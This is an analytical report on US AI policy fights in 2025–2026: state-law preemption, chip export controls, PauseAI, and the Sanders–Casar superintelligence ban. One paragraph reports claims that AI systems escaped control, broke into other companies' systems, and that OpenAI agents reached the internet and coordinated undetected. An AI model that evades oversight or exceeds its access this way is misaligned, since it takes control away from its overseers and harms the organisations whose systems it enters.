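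### Why the vote looked so one-sided

The 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence that the ban never had a chance, because senators voted after they knew the outcome. Once the amendment to remove the ban had a majority, a Republican who voted against it would have defied their state's governor and invited attacks from child safety groups and Bannon's listeners without saving the ban. Trump had not publicly asked senators to keep the ban, so voting for it would not have shown loyalty to him either. Tillis, who cast the one vote against the amendment, had less to fear because he had just announced that he would not run again.

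Cruz insisted afterwards that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He had an interest in blaming her, and the list of Republican doubters makes "easily" hard to believe. Still, the true margin was probably a few votes. Opponents also feared that Thune would restore the ban through a final amendment containing the majority's priorities, which senators often approve along party lines. That would have been difficult after 99 senators had voted to remove the ban, so the size of the vote had some practical value, though it was a poor measure of how close the contest had been.

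If the ban had survived, the House would have had to vote again. Greene promised to oppose the bill if it came back with the ban in it, and the first version had passed by only one vote. Van Beek expected Greene to come under "unbelievable pressure" to give in if hers was the only vote blocking the bill.

### What the compromise revealed about AI safety

The deal that Blackburn accepted for a day is better evidence of how strong the safety movement was than the final vote. It exempted laws protecting children and performers, but not laws about catastrophic risks, such as New York's RAISE Act or SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 that would have made the largest developers take precautions against disasters. Blackburn withdrew when she thought the protections for children and performers would not work, and she does not seem to have minded that laws about catastrophic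 risks were left out.

Transformer therefore calls the result a victory for critics of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and guesses that a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Nobody can test this guess, because no such ban came to a vote. Transformer's account also leaves out Republicans who talked about extreme risks, such as Greene, who said she would not vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines". But she also made an argument about states' rights, and nearly all the other Republican opponents spoke about federalism, children or Big Tech. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) likewise attributes the defeat to senators' reluctance to undercut laws that states had already passed.

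### The second attempt

The ban's supporters began planning another attempt almost at once. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee where the ban had started, said in the week of the vote that he would look for another way to pass preemption. By November, House Republicans were considering adding it to the annual defence authorisation act. Trump, who had kept quiet in July, called for "one Federal Standard" and complained that state overregulation threatened economic growth, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

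Much of the old coalition opposed the plan again. Attorneys general sent Congress another letter, and Bannon attacked the plan on his podcast. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said that "sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters", according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. House members wrote to the leaders of both chambers opposing the plan, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation announced another letter from state lawmakers, with 280 signatures. It had more signatures than the June letter but was less evenly split between the parties, with 103 Republicans and 176 Democrats from 43 states. Trump's open support for preemption may have made Republicans more reluctant to sign.

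The negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill in December. There was no roll call on the question, so the advocates' contribution is even harder to trace than it was in July. Their task was also easier, because a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats could block preemption without Republican allies. This makes the second defeat weaker evidence of the advocates' influence. It does show that opponents could win when Trump was openly against them, although the 60-vote threshold may explain that too.

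Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) describes it as an attempt to impose by order what Congress had refused to pass. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome and withhold part of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. Withholding the money was close to Cruz's method but needed no vote in Congress. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt those protecting children. The proposal, like the June compromise, did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risk.

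The ban's defeat in Congress did not stop the president from pursuing the same aim with his existing powers, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. States could go on enforcing their laws unless a court ruled against them, which left them much better off than the House's ban would have. But a governor deciding whether to sign an AI bill now had to consider the risk of a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money.

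The victories kept the states free to pass new laws. Later in 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans, and New York's governor signed a version of the RAISE Act. The House text would have prevented both states from enforcing these laws. Under Cruz's final text, the states could probably have kept the laws by refusing the money, so the Senate vote was only partly responsible for preserving that freedom.

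Neither defeat produced a federal safety rule. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power. A legislator protecting performers' voices, a governor defending his powers and a group worried about human extinction could all oppose the ban for different reasons, but they would have to agree on much more to write a law together.

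Supporters of preemption can also try again with every large bill, so their opponents have to defeat it each time. In June 2026 another 203 state legislators, working with ARI, wrote to oppose a new proposal, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*. The same month, Roll Call (2026) reported that Blackburn was leading negotiations with the White House over her own preemption package. She wanted it to include the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and protection for performers against digital copies.

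## The fight over chip exports to China

In December 2025, the negotiators who kept preemption out of the defence bill also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had promoted for months. The act would have made chip companies offer their best AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. It had sponsors in both parties and the support of Microsoft and Amazon, and the Senate had passed it in its version of the defence bill. Nvidia, which controls about 80% of the AI chip market according to investingLive (2025), opposed it, and the White House sided with Nvidia. A year later Congress was close to passing stricter controls, after a smuggling scandal had damaged Nvidia's standing.

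### Why the United States restricts chip sales

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and Chinese companies do not yet make chips as good as Nvidia's. The Biden administration began restricting sales to China in 2022. That August it privately told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to export two of its leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, according to The Wire China (2025). Weeks later Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough. A former official recalled that Chinese military exercises had added urgency to steps already under way.

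All this happened before ChatGPT's release and before ARI existed. Donors worried about AI risk may have had some earlier influence through White House staff such as Jason Matheny. But officials who wanted to limit China's military power had little need for a safety group to suggest export controls. By 2025 many members of both parties wanted tight controls for that reason. These "China hawks" were unhappy that Trump had let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in return for a share of the proceeds.

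### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The bill would have required companies to get a licence before selling advanced data-centre chips to customers in a "country of concern", a group of about two dozen countries that includes China, according to Brookings. Before getting a licence, a company would have had to offer the chips publicly for at least 15 days. Any American who asked to buy them on the same terms, and took real steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days, would have had preference.

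The company would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing one within 12 months, and that it was not giving the foreign customer a better deal than it gave American customers. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse any application without this certificate.

The bill's effect would therefore have depended on supply. If Nvidia had chips to spare, it would have faced paperwork and a delay of a few weeks. Supporters could describe the bill as a rule about who goes first, but if American customers were already waiting for chips, it would have worked as a ban on exports to China. Chris MacKenzie of ARI was fairly open about this. In Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025), he called the bill a way for Congress to "take back some control" over exports without contradicting the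 president's H20 policy.

The first draft gave American buyers priority over customers in allied countries too, Tom's Hardware reported, but later versions covered only countries of concern. Moolenaar's text also loosened the rules for some American companies. A "trusted" company could ship chips to its own data centres in most other countries without the usual licence, as long as it kept control of them and did not put most of its computing power abroad. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon would have gained both this exemption and priority in buying chips.

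### The campaigns for and against it

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the measure in the Senate and promoted it as "America First". On 5 September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked Congress to leave it out of the final defence bill, warning that it would "indefinitely pause legitimate global commerce". Four days later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sent Senate leaders a letter supporting the measure, signed by Brad Carson and by Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank.

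The letter is almost entirely about supply. It argues that start-ups and universities were waiting behind larger buyers, and that chips for China used the same scarce memory and production lines. Nvidia had said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'* reports. ARI replied by quoting what Huang had told investors in August, "Everything's sold out." The quote was a good debating point but weaker evidence than it looked. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* notes that the remark was later qualified by a distinction between selling chips and renting them through the cloud. ARI's better argument was that if Nvidia was right and there was no shortage, the bill would cost the company very little.

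Nvidia also blamed such rules on "doomers", a disparaging name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and Gizmodo quoted its phrase "doomer science fiction". The ARI letter does not mention extinction, loss of control or safety testing. Gizmodo wrongly described ARI as "a lobbying group for the AI industry", an understandable mistake because Carson's statement was about speeding up American research and economic growth.

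Nvidia was in effect claiming that safety groups had caused the bill, and that claim needs the same proof as an advocacy group's claim of credit. ARI publicly supported the bill, but no draft or email has emerged to show that a safety group wrote it. Nvidia had an obvious reason to make the claim even without proof, because Republicans who would never oppose a bill for being tough on China might oppose one that came from effective altruists.

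If that was the plan, it did not work in the Senate. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was also urging Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. But Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, had put it in his package of amendments to the defence bill, and Tom Cotton of Arkansas endorsed it. In October the Senate passed the bill, which included the Act, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote covered the whole bill, so it doesn't show how many senators supported the chip measure.

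### How the measure disappeared

The House had passed no matching provision, so supporters had to persuade the negotiators to add one to the final text. On 6 November Banks introduced the measure again as a separate bill. His cosponsors were the Republicans Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025). Amazon joined Microsoft in supporting it that month, and Anthropic had also signalled support, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*.

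By 20 November 2025, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject a bill curbing Nvidia's exports (Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025)). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Washington on 3 December and told reporters outside the House Speaker's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI". Within days the measure had been dropped. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a massive lobbying win.

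The negotiators were still willing to take a hard line on China in other areas. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that a provision on investment in Chinese technology was likely to survive in the same bill. Unlike that provision, the GAIN AI Act faced opposition from both Nvidia and the president, and even its sponsor, Banks, was reluctant to defy Trump. His spokesperson had told Axios in September that the senator "trusts the president's judgment" on China.

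It is harder to say how far Nvidia shaped that judgment. Sacks had long argued for selling more American chips abroad, and China was using its control of rare earth minerals to put pressure on Washington. The White House may have opposed the bill because Huang was persuasive, or because it wanted to keep chips available for bargaining with Beijing. ARI's successes may also have had other causes. Still, an administration that lobbies for a company's position gives that company far more help than any letter could.

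### The H200 decision

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were not included. Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia would first have had to show that no Americans were waiting for H200s, which Huang had described in August as sold out. Without the Act, the president could decide alone, which he did after weeks of talks with advisers (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025)).

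*Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the disagreement behind the decision. Some officials thought the controls had largely failed, because the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had built excellent models anyway and Huawei was improving its own chips. They wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American hardware. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that computing power was America's largest advantage, and quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". Both sides can be partly right, since controls can slow China's developers while encouraging its chip makers.

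Carson said that the decision "puts our competitive edge up for sale", according to Michael West Media's *Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns* (2025). A group of senators also objected, but neither they nor Carson had any formal way to stop it. Nvidia did not get everything it wanted, though, since cabinet members had opposed Blackwell exports and Trump left those chips out.

### Money and access

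| Participant | Lobbying money | Whom it reached in 2025 | Main reason for its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.46 million in 2025, on all issues | Trump and members of Congress, through Huang himself | Sales to China |
| ARI | $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024, the nearest figure | Senate leaders, by letter | Publicly, American supply and national security |
| Microsoft and Amazon | No separate figure for this bill | Congress | Earlier access to scarce chips |
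| China hawks in Congress | None needed | Each other; they wrote the bill | Keeping ahead of China |

Legis1 found that Nvidia spent $1.9 million of its total in the third quarter, when the fight began. The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to the bill, but it was also lobbying over the H20 that summer. Nvidia outspent ARI, but probably not the bill's supporters as a whole, since they include Microsoft, which has a much larger lobbying budget.

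Access explains the result better than money does. ARI could reach the senators who added the measure to a bill, but Huang could reach the president, whose wishes counted most in the private talks that ended the fight. Warren later complained that Huang had found time for "a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago" and a private dinner with Republican senators, but not for a public hearing in June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee (2026)). She was campaigning against Nvidia's exports, so she had reason to make the dinners sound bad.

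### The 2026 defence bill

The hawks tried again with the AI Overwatch Act, sponsored in the House by Brian Mast, a Florida Republican. In January 2026 Sacks endorsed a post suggesting that the bill would undermine the president, and the activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" (Axios (2026)). Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found that many conservative influencers had posted very similar attacks. Mast accused them of copying Nvidia's talking points, including a spelling mistake. The shared mistake suggests a common source, but the Daily Caller News Foundation noted that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign.

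In July congressional leaders moved to put three chip measures into the next defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different one. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The final text again depended on negotiations, and Nvidia and its rival AMD were pressing the administration to have the chip rules removed or softened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

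Nvidia's position in Congress then collapsed. Investigators were examining whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of being a Chinese spy. Huang left his post briefly and returned after Trump vouched for him (Nash 2026, in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed chips were being smuggled but that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

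Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, approved the three measures just before that hearing. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the Match Act covers chip-making equipment. All three appeared in the House's final text, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

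Huang still had access to the president. Trump had called him twice during his absence from the company, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Because Nvidia lost anyway, the 2025 result looks like weaker evidence that access to the president guarantees success. The loss was also smaller than it might seem. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the government could still approve H200 exports case by case, so the bill's chip provisions largely wrote into law the limit Trump had set a year earlier.

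### Dividing the credit

If ARI and other safety groups had stayed out of the 2025 fight, the GAIN AI Act would still have had the support of Banks, Cotton, Warren and Schumer in the Senate, and of Microsoft and Amazon outside it. It would very probably still have entered the Senate's bill and had the same outcome. Without the hawks, it would have had no Republican sponsor and little chance of getting into a defence bill that Republicans controlled. The safety groups' separate effect on the bill's progress was therefore probably small, though they may have helped in ways that are not on the public record.

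ARI most plausibly helped by supplying arguments and allies. Its letter with American Compass gave Republican offices a conservative group to cite. News reports quoted Carson's statement when the bill first appeared, so the sponsors may have told ARI about the bill beforehand, but a press officer can write such a statement in an hour. Drafts from Banks's office would show whether ARI contributed any wording.

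The change between 2025 and 2026 is even harder to credit to ARI, because it had also argued for chip controls before the defeat. The Business Times attributes the late surge of support to anger at Huang. The episode resembles the kind of crisis Jason Green-Lowe wanted advocates to prepare for, except that members of Congress had the bills ready and the crisis was about spying and smuggling.

The GAIN AI Act also reflected the hawks' aims. It would have redirected chips to American companies without reducing the number made. A safety group could still want this if it thought a longer American lead would leave more time for testing. But Moolenaar's text did not require the American buyers to test the models they trained on those chips, and PauseAI would presumably have preferred that nobody use the chips to train more powerful models.

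## PauseAI and the call for a pause in Congress

In early 2023 hardly anyone in Washington wanted AI development to stop. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. PauseAI had campaigned for a halt for most of the time in between, but the available evidence links the bill more strongly to other sources.

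### From an open letter to a bill

The call for a pause first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who was already setting up his own AI company.

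Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring. Longterm Wiki lists protests at Microsoft's Brussels office in May 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit that November, at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, and in 13 countries in May 2024. The site's automated check confirmed four of the five events it lists. The protests stayed small. PauseAI called a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026 the largest AI safety protest to date.

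In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until this had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

Sanders was soon asking for a pause too. Futurism reported that he had begun a campaign against the "unregulated sprint to develop and deploy AI". In February he told the Senate that a profound technological revolution had begun, according to the Congressional Record (2026). In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safety legislation. He announced the superintelligence bill with Casar on 3 September, and Axios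 called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

| | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories themselves, or governments if they refused |
| PauseAI US | Training runs above a threshold of computing power | Until it is safe to proceed | Governments, under an international treaty |
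| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and other advanced AI for a time | Permanently for superintelligence; until federal rules are in place for the rest | A new US department, with international agreements to follow |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first is so broad that some models already on sale arguably meet it, at least for work done on a computer. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*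 (2026) reports that the ban would also cover warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons.

Developers of permitted systems would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing anything to the public. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

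The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), arguing that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

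### What PauseAI US does

PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's separate American group, sends volunteers to their own representatives, on the theory that legislators listen more carefully to voters in their district. Its lobbying days in April 2026 are the best-documented example. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, volunteers began by asking each office to support a global treaty and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask the office to support Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill.

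The organisers also prepared answers to the usual objection about China. Volunteers were to say that Beijing does not want to lose control of AI either and that bitter rivals made arms agreements during the Cold War. They were also to say that inspectors could check whether each side was keeping its word, because so few companies make advanced chips.

The group's size is less clear than its methods. PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups, but the participant at the April conference put the number at about 30 and the goal for the end of the year at roughly 75. Both counts could be right if some groups have lapsed or if new ones formed after April. The number of people who had appointments in Congress the week of the conference, 60 or more, is probably a better guide to its committed membership than either count of local groups.

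PauseAI US has a small budget even for this field. It raised $100,000 in one fundraiser, which it said would cover more than a third of its costs for 2025. That implies an annual budget of under $300,000, about a ninth of what Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent in 2024. The international PauseAI says it has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety. Gates used to run a grassroots group, and the organisations in the survey wrote most of its descriptions themselves.

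PauseAI US has claimed one legislative success. In a fundraising appeal, it said that supporters had reported making more than 1,000 calls to Congress, and that 500 of those calls had gone "toward successfully preventing AI regulation preemption". Preemption failed twice in 2025, but Mike Davis, the conservative lawyer, claimed 9,000 contacts from his supporters in the July fight alone, so 500 calls were at most a small part of the pressure on senators.

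### Neighbouring groups

The groups that want AI development to stop use very different tactics, though journalists and opponents sometimes treat them as one movement. PauseAI advertised its April 2026 rally at the Capitol as peaceful, lawful and fully permitted by the Capitol Police. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. It wants the government to shut down OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), according to the *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Futurism reported hunger strikes in San Francisco and London in 2025, which it described as spontaneous protests by activists.

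ControlAI shares PauseAI's fear of superintelligence but focuses on briefing lawmakers. Its staff meet them one at a time, explain the risk, and ask them to support a public statement. More than 100 British parliamentarians have done so. This approach needs few people and produces a list of names anyone can check.

PauseAI thinks briefings alone achieve too little because a legislator who is convinced may still do nothing. It cites Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who, by PauseAI's account, agreed with the group at a conference in Brussels but said she needed to see more public support. PauseAI and ControlAI could therefore help each other, with ControlAI making the case and PauseAI showing that voters care. Having both groups at work also makes it harder to tell which one persuaded a given lawmaker.

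### What put the demand into the bill

No public document shows PauseAI US taking part in drafting the Sanders and Casar bill. The participant at the April conference describes visiting five congressional offices, neither sponsor's among them, but other volunteers may have visited those two offices that week. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not name any advocacy group, but politicians seldom credit lobbyists when they announce a bill.

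The bill's text offers slightly more evidence about PauseAI's influence. PauseAI says that it wants a binding international treaty and never asks for one country to stop alone. The bill would make American companies stop first and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to this. If PauseAI had shaped the draft, it would probably have put more emphasis on a treaty.

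Sanders himself has mostly credited scientists. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) describes a long post in which he cited Hinton and Bengio and complained that Congress had done nothing since the 2023 letter. His office's March press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted the letter's call for governments to "institute a moratorium". It also quoted the heads of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with similar warnings from experts and industry leaders.

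These quotations are the best evidence that advocacy contributed to the bill, because an advocacy organisation, the Future of Life Institute, wrote the 2023 letter, chose its demand and collected the scientists' signatures. The September bill also combines the main ideas of the institute's two statements, a pause on advanced systems and a prohibition on superintelligence. Sanders could have arrived at the prohibition without reading the 2025 statement, but he had certainly read the 2023 letter or a summary of it. PauseAI US took money from the institute and repeated the demand for a pause for three years, but it has a weaker claim to credit because Sanders could have found the letter without its help.

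The sponsors justified the September bill by citing a series of accidents. In their announcement, they said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and broke into other companies' systems. They also described an incident, made public in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated with one another. The company took nearly two weeks to discover it. Sanders had already been calling for a pause for months before these incidents became known, but they may well explain why he added a permanent ban in September.

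Local opposition to data centres had also created a much larger constituency for a pause than PauseAI could. Hundreds of community groups were fighting new sites over electricity bills, water and noise. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor placed the March bill in the context of an energy crisis and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure. But the sponsors' summary of the September bill is entirely about dangerous capabilities and does not mention electricity or water. Opposition to data centres probably made it politically easier for Sanders to demand a pause, but his stated reasons for a ban came from scientists and from the companies' own failures.

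Sanders would very likely have proposed a similar bill even if PauseAI US had never existed. The group may have made the idea a little more familiar to congressional staff, which was its stated aim, but it would need much better evidence to claim credit for the bill.

### The radical flank effect

PauseAI US expects most of its influence to come through other groups' proposals. It tells donors, "If we fall short and get strong regulation, that's still a better world." Social scientists call this kind of influence a radical flank effect. An extreme group can help moderates in the same movement by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look extreme.

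The best-known historical test of the idea is Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which found that outside donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as Black activism became more radical during the 1960s. The timing is consistent with radicals helping moderates raise money, but the moderates' own successes and a general rise in public attention could also have increased donations.

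Experiments can address this problem by changing only the radical group. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg did this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with 2,772 participants in two online studies, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the experimenters varied how radical a second group in the same movement was. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

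That distinction is awkward for PauseAI, which combines a radical demand with ordinary tactics. In the experiments, that combination did not help moderates. Stop AI is closer to the kind of group that did help them, and PauseAI might be one of the moderates that benefit. However, the radicals themselves lose support. In six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), people gave less support to movements that used extreme actions such as blocking highways.

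A study outside the laboratory found a small effect in the same direction as the 2022 experiments. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that month could have contributed.

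None of these studies concerns AI, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether a demand for a pause changes support for milder AI rules. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to messages about AI's harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. In a 2026 trial, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100, which suggests that talking about extinction is a poor way to recruit volunteers.

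Members of Congress may also respond differently from survey participants, since they have to choose between bills. A senator who dislikes a total ban can vote for audits and tell worried constituents that he has acted. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, lists half a dozen other AI bills and considers only the Sanders and Casar ban substantially more ambitious, so such a senator has plenty of milder options. But their existence is not evidence of a flank effect. Common Dreams reported that two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill for voluntary AI guidelines on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced theirs, so they must have written it before seeing how people reacted to the ban.

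### Whether pause campaigns hurt moderate groups

Critics inside and outside the AI safety movement worry that a congressional aide who has heard a request to halt AI may be less willing to listen to a later request for safety audits, especially if both visitors talk about extinction. At the April conference, the entrepreneur Connor Leahy recalled an aide greeting him with "are you the idiots who want China to win?" He replied that a pause by one country would obviously be foolish and that he wanted an international deal, and the aide reportedly became more interested.

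Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act is better evidence for the critics. The company blamed "doomers" for a bill about who could buy chips first, although ARI, which supported the bill, does not ask for a pause. Opponents can therefore use a movement's most extreme position against its moderates. It is less clear that this loses the moderates votes, since the Senate passed the chip measure anyway. Nvidia could also have used the word "doomer" without PauseAI, because prominent scientists and company heads had been warning of extinction since 2023.

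Moderate groups have easily distanced themselves from the proposed ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but that his group preferred "a more measured approach". His statement sounded more moderate because others had proposed a ban. PauseAI expects to help moderate groups in this way, but there is no sign yet that the contrast has won Steinhauser's group any votes.

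PauseAI responds to critics that an organised public helps any serious safety policy, including ones weaker than a pause. It also argues that a simple demand is more honest and easier to explain than a technical one. To protect its reputation, the international group requires its chapters to follow a code of conduct, can withdraw their right to use the name, and says it will refuse to work with anyone who advocates violence. These rules reduce the risk that a member's behaviour will discredit other groups, but they don't address the objection that the demand itself puts officials off.

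A field experiment like Kalla and Broockman's on access to congressional offices could test that objection. Advocates could send a pause request to a random half of a group of offices, then have a moderate organisation ask all of them for a meeting about audits. With several hundred offices, they could detect a large change in how many agreed to meet, though probably not a small one.

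## The Senate's 2026 negotiations on a frontier AI bill

Three months before Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, two House members released a milder bill on frontier AI, which several advocacy groups also opposed. Senate leaders soon began negotiating their own bill, but the talks stalled in September 2026 before they had published a text. Enough details leaked to count how many of the advocates' demands the senators had accepted, but that count is poor evidence of the advocates' influence. The House bill attracted less attention but provides much better evidence.

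### The House draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies that broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day.

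These developers would also have had to hire private "independent verification organizations" to keep checking whether their plans worked, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, would have licensed the verifiers. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had been getting $15 million.

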